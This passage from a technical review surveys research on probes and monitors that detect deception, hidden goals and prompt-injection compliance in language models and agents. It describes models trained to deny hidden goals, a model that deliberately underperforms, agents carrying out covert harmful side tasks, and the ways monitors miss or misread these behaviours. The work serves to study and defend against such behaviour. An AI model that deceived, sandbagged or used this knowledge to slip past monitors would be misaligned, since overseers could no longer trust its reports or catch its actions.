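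Even the lower figure would be useful if deception were common. But if only 10 of 10,000 replies were deceptive, the probe would catch about seven of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in fifteen would be correct.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that their probe sometimes gave high scores to completely honest replies, and they acknowledged that it partly responds to whether a scenario is about deception.

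### Honest replies that trigger the probes

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of these probes on honest replies that look like deception. Some prompts asked for sarcasm or for "wrong answers only", so the model wrote false statements as an open joke. Others asked it to answer as an alien or a medieval peasant, who would get facts wrong without trying to mislead anyone. The rest asked it to rehearse a deceptive line as an actor, translate it or paraphrase it. The probes often had high false alarm rates on these tests.

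Different kinds of false alarm suggest different explanations. A probe that detects false statements could raise an alarm on sarcasm. An alarm on a translated lie is harder to explain that way, because an accurate translation is a correct answer to the request. The probe may instead be responding to the words, or to the intention of the person who supposedly wrote the line.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared earlier probes that differ mainly in their training data. They had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Most probes separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones fairly well, but the difference in prompts was enough to separate them. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the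 character's prompt, so that only the answers differed.

They also built three tests in which some other property works against the truth:

- **Likelihood:** examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the wrong answer is in square brackets while the right one isn't.

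The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The first two rows are probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the last is the probe that von Klinski and colleagues propose.

| What the training data contrasts | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
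| Role-play with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and false answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, including false answers that the prompt demands | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on instructions ranks an obedient wrong answer as more honest than a disobedient right one in 83% of pairs, possibly because of its training data. The inserted statements are true, so they follow the instruction to be honest but violate the instruction to be deceptive. A probe trained on these pairs could learn to treat disobedience as a sign of deception.

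The new probe's training data includes questions where the prompt requires a wrong answer, which makes its perfect scores on the three added tests less surprising. Its result with the same character prompt is better evidence, since its training data contains no characters. Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three added tests but reached only 0.171 with the same character prompt.

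The two sets of stress tests use incompatible definitions of lying. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false answer as honest, while von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false answer as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying by what the default assistant believes, because a user receives the same misinformation whichever character the model is playing. This definition is reasonable for a monitor that protects users from false claims, but it means that their best probe detects falsehood and would probably flag the peasant's answer. A probe for the intention to deceive should flag neither answer unless the character is trying to mislead someone.

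### Results across kinds of deception

To find out which training choices matter most, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. If every pair of instructions produced the same general intention to deceive, we would expect their wording to matter much less.

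They tested the original instructions on ten datasets and got an average AUROC of 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 for a game in which the model has to convince someone, 0.518 for deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 for questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK result to 0.697. Part of this gain comes only from correcting the direction of the scores, since reversing the original scores would give 0.626.

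The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is inflated because the researchers chose each probe by its results on that same dataset. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The hidden states therefore contain enough information to separate the groups, though these probes may rely on quirks of their datasets.

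Several of these datasets come from *Liars' Bench* (2025), for which Kretschmar and colleagues collected lies that models told on instruction or after further training. Cooney and colleagues report that the instruction-trained probes had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the *Liars' Bench* settings. So did an older detector, which uses the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

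Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. A probe could rank lies above honest statements and still score 0.5 if all its scores in a new setting fell on the same side of the threshold. The poor results show that a threshold chosen in one setting can't be trusted in another, but they aren't enough to show that the hidden states lack information about lying.

### When "told to lie" and "lied" are the same label

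Probes trained on instructions are often tested on models that follow those instructions. If a model always lies when told to and never otherwise, the labels "was told to lie" and "lied" agree on every example, so no result on such data can show which of the two the probe detects. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing".

If d_deceptive is the share of trials in which the model lies after an instruction to lie, and d_honest is the share in which it lies after an instruction to be honest, the two labels agree at the rate

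γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

when there are equally many trials of each kind. Jayabahu measured these rates in a game where a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a rival asks for it. The table converts the rates into counts for 1,000 trials with each instruction.

| Model and instruction to deceive | Told to lie, lied | Told to lie, told the truth | Told to be honest, lied | Told to be honest, told the truth | Labels agree |
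|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, direct order to lie | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B, softened order | 890 | 110 | 0 | 1,000 | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct order to lie | 688 | 312 | 118 | 882 | 78.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, hint only | 38 | 962 | 0 | 1,000 | 51.9% |

Only the trials in the third and fourth columns can separate the two explanations, because in those trials the instruction and the behaviour differ. To collect 25 of them, a researcher needs about 25/(1 − γ) trials in total, where γ is the fraction of trials in which the two labels agree. That is 500 trials if γ is 0.95 and 2,500 if it is 0.99, and no number is enough if the labels always agree.

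Jayabahu also trained probes to detect the instruction, then tested whether, among trials where the model had been told to lie, the scores were higher when it actually lied. Two wordings of the instruction had enough obedient and disobedient trials for this test, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. In a further experiment, the inserted replies did not state the bit, so none of them could be a lie. A probe still separated the two instructions with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.95 on new wordings and new rounds of the game.

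The training pairs of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues have the same limitation, since the inserted replies, in their words quoted by Jayabahu, "are not written by the model and contain no actual deception". Good results on lies the model writes itself are therefore necessary evidence, and they are most informative when honest and deceptive replies follow the same prompt.

The same ambiguity can make a probe look worse than it is. In the main version of the game, the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on allies can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma model until it lied to rivals every time, and the ally-trained probe then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the low score is not evidence that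 the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe.

The bit was written in the prompt, so the second probe may have been reading a stored copy of it. In a version where the model had to work out the bit, a similar probe also reached 1.000, though only in later layers and in a model that lied in only some trials. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the low MASK result. The experiments show that an AUROC below 0.5 is not enough to conclude that a model has concealed or lost what it knows.

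### Deception without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt contained a scenario and a fact. Some prompts instructed the model to be honest or to deceive, and others gave it only a reason to deceive. Another language model classified each reply to the prompts without instructions as honest, as leaving out the fact, or as making something up.

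| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, reply tokens | Instructed, reply tokens | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, reply tokens | Instructed, reply tokens | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, reply tokens | Spontaneous, reply tokens | 0.981 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, reply tokens | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.604 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred almost perfectly to instructed deception, but transfer in the other direction was weaker. Luikham suggests that the spontaneous signal is subtler, so a probe that learns it also works on the more obvious cases. The instructed test may also be easier. Its labels are based on the instruction, not on what the model wrote, so a probe could do well just by detecting the instruction to deceive.

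The original probes transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception, which is evidence that they detect more than the instruction, because the spontaneous prompts contain no instruction to deceive. Probes transfer poorly when they have to identify the kind of deception. A classifier trained on instructed replies recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest replies.

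The last row of the table, which matters most for early warning, shows that the probe barely predicts whether the model will deceive just before the reply begins. The model may not have decided yet. In the car sale, this kind of probe would give little warning before the seller speaks. It would become accurate during the reply, when a text classifier could also look for a false or missing answer. Luikham did not compare the probes with a text classifier.

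Yet the last prompt token gave the best direction for steering. Luikham took the difference-in-means direction from honesty to deception at that token and added it to every token during generation. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average fabrication score for spontaneous prompts rose from 6.2 to 84.8 with the instructed direction and to 45.9 with the spontaneous one. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into replies that the judge no longer counted as fabricated. Subtracting random directions did the same for 35%, which is high for a control, and the sample was small.

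Detection and steering also used different directions. Over the reply tokens, the instructed and spontaneous directions overlapped considerably, with cosines of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the last prompt token, the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01. Two nearly orthogonal directions can therefore both increase deception, and a direction that changes behaviour can come from a token where individual runs are almost indistinguishable. The results come from one model, so it isn't clear how general they are.

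### Lies instilled by training

A model might also deceive because training taught it to, even if the prompt contains no instruction or motive to deceive. Researchers study this with models they have trained to hide something, but such a model isn't necessarily lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

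They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their chain of thought. One model believes the user is a woman. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine "allée" and explains in its chain of thought that it did so because of the user's gender. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and then does.

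Detectors that read hidden states or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that the prompt asked for. On lies that models had been trained to tell, the instruction-trained probe and the detector based on token probabilities fell to about 0.5. A probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" reached 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

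Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this selection is hard to avoid. To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to establish what it believes by some other method, so they can only test on lies they can already detect.

### Probes trained on knowing falsehoods

The best evidence for deception probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). They trained larger probes on 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model's last reply contains a knowing falsehood, a statement the model believes to be false. In the training data, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the label does not depend on which model is being studied.

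About three quarters of the examples end with a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?". Both the truth of the earlier answer and the "Yes" or "No" reply can vary. After a false answer, "Yes" is a falsehood and "No" is an honest admission, so the same topic, incentive and earlier lie can appear with either label. This makes it much harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising that a conversation is about deception.

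The researchers use a similar contrast when they test a probe. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", insert "Yes" and "No" in turn as the reply, and subtract the probe's score after "No" from its score after "Yes". If the seller has hidden the leak, the probe might give 0.9 after "Yes" and 0.2 after "No", a difference of 0.7. If the seller has answered honestly, the scores might be 0.3 and 0.8, a difference of −0.5. The subtraction removes the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

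The researchers first tested the probes on agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, a hidden instruction to carry out a harmful side task. In the SHADE-Arena scenarios, the best probe detected steps after the side task began with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agent's actions. In the BashArena scenarios, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes' advantage was larger at a false alarm rate of 1%, where one probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. Accuracy on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the researchers had used all their training data.

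The comparison partly reflects a difference in access to the agent's system prompt, which contained the instruction for the side task. The language models could not see the prompt, while the agent's hidden states can carry information from it. A probe that detected only the instruction would also flag steps before the side task began, which the researchers counted as negatives. The pooled results don't show how often the probes made that mistake.

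#### When the transcript cannot reveal the lie

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran three kinds of test in which, they say, the transcript alone cannot identify the falsehood. In two of them, the probes could still be relying on the text. In one, a model gives the same answer to an exam question ten times out of ten, then sometimes changes it after a hint. The hint appears to remain in the prompt, so a classifier might succeed by checking whether the answer matches it. In the other, models developed in China answer politically sensitive questions, and nearly all the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. A different language model labeled the answers by reading them, so an informed reader could identify many of these falsehoods too.

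The test with hidden goals is much stronger. It uses seven of the models from Cooney and colleagues and one new one. Two models deny a goal in the same words, but only one of them has it. Without the chain of thought, the transcripts are structurally identical, so a text classifier has no cues to use. The probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

This comparison involves two different models, so the probe might be responding to some unrelated effect of their training. The researchers also compared each model's denials of the goal it had with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at maths. The maths model's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of its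 own hidden behaviour. The researchers suspect that without the example it didn't really believe it had the goal.

The probe might still be recognising a subject from the model's training. The new model provides a test of this because it promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally with users on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, at a false alarm rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal on the free tier. Familiarity with the subject can't explain most of this difference, since the subject is the same in both cases. The AUROC on the free tier was still 0.75, which suggests that some of the signal remains.

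These results address several objections to the earlier probes. In the hidden-goal test, the probe can't be detecting an instruction to lie, because there is none, and it can't get its result from the visible words. The test also shows that probes can work on models where Cooney and colleagues had found little signal, although the two studies' metrics, AUROC and balanced accuracy, are not directly comparable. However, the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the chain of thought, so lies without such reasoning may be harder to detect.

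The probe may not have been necessary. The researchers also calculated how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it had been truthful. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 on the hidden-goal models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The model's output probabilities can apparently be used to detect its false denials about as well as its hidden states can, though the best probes did better on the agent tasks.

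Hollinsworth and colleagues also say they do not try to detect deceptive intent. They label their training data as if a model believes whatever the conversation clearly establishes. A seller that denied the leak because it overlooked it on its list would therefore get the same label as one that hid it on purpose. A seller that answered "The last owner never complained about oil" might mislead the buyer without saying anything false, and the probe is not trained to catch that. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that a model that believes its harmful conduct is right may show no sign of deceit.

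## Whether a probe reads the situation or the coming action

An agent can delete a file or send money without saying anything false, so a monitor for agents has to predict the action itself. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) reports three negative results for such predictions. In Sinha's summary, one direction perfectly separated examples the researchers had constructed (AUROC 1.000) but raised no alarm before the model's own unsafe actions, either in 143 contexts from just before the model's turn or in 342 cases that began with a prefilled reply.

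Bad luck is unlikely to explain why the direction missed the unsafe actions in all 143 contexts. If the contexts were independent, a direction that caught just 3% of unsafe actions would miss all of them only about 1% of the time. But a detector that raises no alarms at its chosen threshold may still score unsafe cases higher than safe ones. The best probe for future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, so the hidden states apparently contained some information about what the model would do.

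### How one score can mix two comparisons

Sinha suspects that such failures come from the contrast used to train the probe. He ran Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates workplaces for tool-using agents. The model received 40 office tasks, each once without an attack and once with each of six planted instructions, which gave 40 clean cases and 240 exposed cases. It made an unsafe tool call in 141 of the exposed cases and none in the other 99.

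His first probe learned to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the other 139. It averages the hidden states of each group and scores a new state by which average is closer. Its overall AUROC was 0.736, but against the 99 exposed cases in which the model did not comply, it was only 0.629. AUROC is an average over pairs, so the overall figure can be split by comparison group. If every unsafe case outranks every clean one,

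(99 × 0.629 + 40 × 1) / 139 = 0.736

This matches the reported figure. A detector that responded only to exposure would get half credit for ties on the 99 exposed cases and full credit on the other 40, for a score of (99 × 0.5 + 40 × 1) / 139 = 0.644. Exposure alone could therefore account for about three fifths of the probe's improvement over chance.

The mix of comparison cases also affects the probe's score. With 99 clean cases and 40 exposed but safe ones, the same probe would score (40 × 0.629 + 99 × 1) / 139 = 0.893, without predicting the model's action any better.

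These scores cover all three steps of each run, including the last, when the model acts. When Sinha left that step out, the probe's AUROC among exposed cases rose slightly, from 0.629 to 0.672. A classifier that used descriptions from a natural language autoencoder depended much more on the last step. Without it, the classifier's AUROC among exposed cases fell from 0.934 to 0.556.

### Training only on exposed cases

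Sinha then trained probes to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the 99 exposed but safe ones, again using only the steps before the action. As the first section reported, the best probe only matched a text classifier. He repeated the experiment with two other models and tested whether the results held on unfamiliar tasks. In ordinary cross-validation, the same office task can appear in both the training and test data with different planted instructions. The figures in parentheses come from a stricter version that keeps all cases of a task in the same fold.

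| Model | Unsafe among exposed | First probe: exposure | First probe: coming action | Probe trained on exposed cases | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 141 of 240 | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 (0.795) | 0.855 (0.780) |
| Mistral-7B | 167 of 480 | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 (0.856) | 0.945 (0.806) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 201 of 480 | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 (0.905) | 0.921 (0.905) |

The new training contrast explains only about half of the rise from 0.672 to 0.853 for Qwen, because Sinha also changed the classifier. The original kind of probe rose to 0.763 with the new contrast. The rest of the gain came from switching to logistic regression, and he did not report logistic regression results for the old contrast.

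For Mistral, the first probe usually ranked exposed but safe cases below clean ones, which is why it scored 0.282. Sinha points out that 313 of the probe's 353 comparison cases were exposed but safe, so the training contrast was already close to the one he recommends. The mix of cases can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo had a similar mix (279 of 319) and its probe ranked exposed cases above clean ones. It is hard to predict what a probe learns from a mixed contrast using only the number of cases of each kind.

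The Mistral results are also the best evidence that hidden states contain information beyond the text. On unfamiliar tasks, the text classifier's score fell from 0.945 to 0.806, while the probe's fell only from 0.896 to 0.856. But the two tied for OLMo, and the probe led by 0.007 for Qwen, with a 95% interval from −0.097 to 0.111 on one set of folds.

The Qwen probe learned more than which planted instructions tend to succeed. When Sinha held out each of the six attack goals in turn, the probe scored 0.81 to 0.95, while knowing only the goal could give at most 0.63. The probe was also about as accurate two steps before the action (0.878) as one step before (0.871). If the model settled on the action gradually, we might expect the later step to be more informative. The probe may instead be using something present from the start, such as how well the planted instruction fits the user's request.

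To catch 90% of Qwen's unsafe actions, even the best of these probes would also have to flag 34% of the exposed cases in which the model behaved safely. It transferred poorly, with an AUROC of 0.572 on other forms of attack and 0.684 on travel tasks. The simpler averaging probe did better, at 0.756 and 0.837, as did the text classifier, at 0.794 and 0.717. The travel tasks produced only 15 unsafe actions, so it is uncertain whether the averaging probe is better than the text classifier on them.

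Sinha suggests that the training contrast might explain the results of Fomin and colleagues, but he did not rerun their experiments. The two failures also look different, since his first probe raised an alarm in every exposed case, while their direction raised none before the unsafe actions they examined. A better contrast might have helped them, but a threshold chosen on unrepresentative examples could also explain the lack of alarms.

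### Asking the model to forecast its own action

Instead of using a probe, a developer could ask the model whether it is about to comply. Sinha showed Qwen the same context and had it rate, from 0 to 100, how likely exposure and compliance were. Its ratings detected exposure almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969 to 1.000, but predicted compliance with an AUROC of only 0.615 on the main tasks and 0.442 on other forms of attack. Testing this monitor only on attacked and clean cases would therefore miss how poorly it predicts compliance.

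Translating hidden states into words also lost most of the signal. A classifier trained on the autoencoder's descriptions of exposed cases scored 0.570, compared with 0.853 for the probe that used the hidden states directly. Using three descriptions of each hidden state instead of one raised the score to 0.704, so some of the loss came from random variation in the descriptions. Both classifiers still did worse than the one that used the original text. These results come from one small model and one published autoencoder, and a larger model might forecast its own behaviour better.

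### The same starting point with different outcomes

Comparing only exposed cases controls for the presence of an attack, but not for other differences between prompts. The 141 unsafe cases and the 99 safe ones combine different tasks with different planted instructions, and the attack may be more likely to succeed with some combinations than with others. In the car sale, this would be like comparing a seller who hides a serious leak with one who discloses a minor scratch.

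Sinha calls the model's later unsafe action "commitment", but his experiment can't measure commitment the way resampling does, because he always had the model pick its most likely token, which gave each prompt just one continuation. A probe could predict the unsafe action well by estimating how tempting each prompt was, without detecting any decision.

To tell whether a probe reads the situation or the coming action, researchers need several outcomes from the same starting point. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) continues an agent's run several times from the same state after exposure to the attack. It labels a continuation as compliant if the agent makes a consequential tool call that contains the attacker's details, such as an account number. A probe applied at the branching point gives every continuation the same score, because they share the same hidden state. At best, the probe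 can predict what share of them will comply, which is the quantity that defines commitment. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) appears to refer to this study when it reports that early probes do not reliably outperform text baselines.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) controls for the type of action instead. Its comparison cases include the same action carried out with permission, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising, say, that the agent is about to send an email. Across all versions of the prompts, hidden states did not outperform text. When the prompts put no pressure on the agent, a trained text classifier scored 0.76, compared with 0.67 for hidden states. When the agent had instructions to leave permissions out of its written reasoning, forecasts from hidden states improved, while those of a monitor that read the reasoning did not.

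### Exposure can have its own stand-ins

A probe meant to detect attacks may respond to something else. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) examine the usual test, which compares moments when an agent has just read a planted instruction with other moments in the same attacked runs. They built a classifier that used four numbers for position in the conversation and three for text lengths. It scored 0.91 to 0.98 without using the words or the hidden states.

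They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the planted instruction. They also tested harmless notices laid out like an attack and harmless instructions meant for human readers. The table gives medians over six models for applications included in the probes' training data.

| Probe | AUROC, attack against clean twin | Clean twins flagged | Attack-like notices flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
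|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 90% |
| Different classifier, same training data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% |
| Different classifier, with clean twins and notices in training | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% |

The standard probe scored about 0.99 on the usual test, so the test failed to show most of the problem. As with Sinha's probes, the classifier and the training cases both mattered, but most of the reduction in false alarms came from the training cases. Adding clean moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than adding clean twins. No probe trained on the harmless instructions, so the drop from 90% to 33% suggests that the improvement generalized to some extent.

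The improvement was less complete in new applications. The retrained probe flagged only 6% of clean twins, but at the default threshold it caught 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. For four of the six models, the agent had complied with far fewer of the attacks the probe missed than of those it caught. An exposure probe can therefore partly indicate whether the model complied, perhaps because a planted instruction that the model ignores leaves a weaker trace.

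Sinha's clean cases come from the same tasks and steps as his attacked ones, so position can't explain his exposure score of 1.000. Text length might explain it, since a planted instruction usually makes the prompt longer, and he reports no baseline that uses length alone. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) sensibly proposes that if information like prompt length separates the groups almost perfectly, researchers may claim only that a probe distinguishes clean from attacked runs in their data, not that it detects malicious content.

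### Needing a tool and calling one

Probes can also fail to distinguish an action from the need for it when nobody is attacking the model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, had six models attempt tasks without tools and labelled a tool as necessary if the model failed. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Sinha warns from this result that a probe trained on attacked and clean cases may detect an upcoming tool call rather than an attack.

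The label marks whether a task needs a tool, however, and models often call tools they don't need. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The hard tasks include trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented entities, so it should often be possible to predict the label from the text alone, but the main results do not include a text classifier for comparison. The probe's AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.96 within each difficulty level, but each level mixes 15 kinds of task, and some of those may need a tool much more often than others.

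Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured separately whether a model needed a tool and whether it used one. They counted a calculator as unnecessary only if the model solved the arithmetic problem in all ten attempts without it. They then gave the model the calculator and recorded whether it used it. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows how well a perfect detector of need would predict the call.

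| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | AUROC of perfect need detector for calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 438 | 140 | 1,526 | 1,896 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 253 | 581 | 481 | 2,685 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 419 | 1,204 | 335 | 2,042 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 526 | 1,559 | 600 | 1,315 | 0.46 |

For Qwen3-8B, for example, the tool was necessary in 438 of the 1,964 cases with a call (22.3%) and unnecessary in 1,896 of the 2,036 cases without one (93.1%). Since the detector has only two possible scores, its AUROC is the average of these shares, or 0.577. A probe that measured need perfectly could therefore predict the action only slightly better than chance.

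Cheng and colleagues trained separate probes for whether a model needs a tool and whether it will use one. Both probes often worked, but in the late layers at the last token, their directions were nearly at right angles. The researchers conclude that models often represent the need for a tool but fail to act on it.

The evidence that the model recognises the need is weaker than the evidence that its actions don't match the need. Cheng and colleagues treat the need probe's output as the model's belief, but they trained the probe on the correct labels. An accurate probe rarely disagrees with those labels, so most mismatches between need and action will appear to arise after the model has recognised the need. In arithmetic, the probe could also rely on the length and complexity of the expression rather than on the model's judgement of its own limits. Need was harder to predict on factual questions,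 where the wording reveals less about difficulty.

### Predicting when an agent needs its memory

Agents on long tasks have a similar choice about their own history. They may need to condense old material (compression) or retrieve evidence no longer in the context (recall). Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 agent runs for *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*. Another language model labelled the points where compression or recall was needed.

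A linear probe on the hidden state before the agent's next action scored 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall. The table compares simpler predictors with a slightly different version of the probe, which Wang and colleagues used to study how much history the probe needs.

| Information available | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Length, number of turns and last tool | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Words in recent history | 0.616 | 0.610 |
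| Hidden state, instructions and task only | 0.604 | 0.717 |
| Hidden state, with the two latest interactions | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Hidden state, with full history | 0.829 | 0.780 |

Wang and colleagues caution that their text classifiers received less input than the full-history probe. The fourth row is a fairer comparison because its hidden state also comes from a short recent history. The probe there still scores about 0.15 higher than the word-based classifier for both labels, though a stronger text baseline might narrow the gap.

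The third row suggests that much of the recall signal comes from the task. A probe on a hidden state computed before any of the history scores 0.717, so it can apparently predict recall from the kind of task, without detecting that this agent has just found that it lacks something. Compression depends more on the history, but length and the number of turns predict much of it.

The labels record another model's judgement of what was needed, not what the agent did next, so none of these scores shows that an agent intends to compress or retrieve anything. Wang and colleagues claim only that the hidden states are predictive.

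### The user's intention

A probe can also detect the intention of someone other than the model, even when there is no attacker. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied messages in which people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either recognition or criticism. The messages came in pairs that ended with identical words, and only an earlier clause revealed which response the person wanted.

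Just before Qwen2.5-3B replied, a probe identified the person's intention with an accuracy of 1.00, even for phrasings that were not in the probe's training data. A classifier based on individual words scored 0.48, about chance. In another version, both kinds of message contained an explicit request, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting a request. Across four models, it scored 0.90 to 1.00, compared with 0.69 for the word-based classifier.

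An intention is harder to detect when the person never states it. Someone who mentions that the object is a birthday present probably wants appreciation, while someone who plans to put it in a portfolio may want criticism. Probes for six models scored 0.87 to 0.95 on such cases, compared with 0.65 from the words alone. Since messages about presents also sound warmer than messages about portfolios, Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. It scored 0.63 to 0.83, depending on the model, so warmth probably accounts for only part of the signal.

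The word-based classifier is a weak baseline, because anyone who reads "Be blunt" knows what the person wants. The experiment shows that hidden states represent the intention across different wordings, but it doesn't show that they reveal anything a reader couldn't learn from the text.

It also shows how poorly the user's intention can predict the model's action. The probe correctly classified all 60 messages from people who wanted recognition, but Qwen2.5-3B gave them the response they wanted only 65% of the time and otherwise offered criticism or advice. If the same scores had been used to predict that the model would hold back its feedback, they would have been wrong for about 21 of the 60 messages.

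## Whether changing the feature changes the behaviour

The last of the four tests is whether changing a feature changes what the model does. The experiments that swapped planned rhymes and added the tool-call vector tested this.

### Patching, its approximation and steering

To measure the effect of a patch, let M be a number that describes the output, such as the log-probability that the car seller chooses CONCEAL_ISSUE. If a is the original activation and a′ is its replacement from another run, then

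effect = M(a′) − M(a)

Measuring this for every attention head takes a separate run per head and per text. Attribution patching estimates it from the slope of M at the original activation:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Suppose a is a single number that the patch would raise from 1 to 3, and M rises by 0.4 per unit of a when a is 1. The estimated effect is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, but if M levels off on the way to 3, the true effect might be only 0.5. The advantage is speed, because two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once, as *AtP* (2024) explains.

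The errors can be large. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2. The approximation is therefore most useful for deciding which components to patch exactly.

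Steering adds a direction d with a strength α:

h ← h + αd

Patching shows that something in the replaced activation affects the behaviour, but that activation carries everything that differs between the two runs at that point. Steering can test whether one direction has the same effect across many texts. But it can push hidden states to values that never occur naturally, so the behaviour may change just because the model is malfunctioning.

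### Replacing the output of attention heads

Merrill and Srivastava used patching to test whether a small set of attention heads supports the commitment to deceive. For each deceptive juncture, they compared the deceptive sentence with an honest continuation of the same preceding text. They then ran the model on the deceptive sentence but replaced the selected heads' activations at each token with those from the matching position in the honest continuation.

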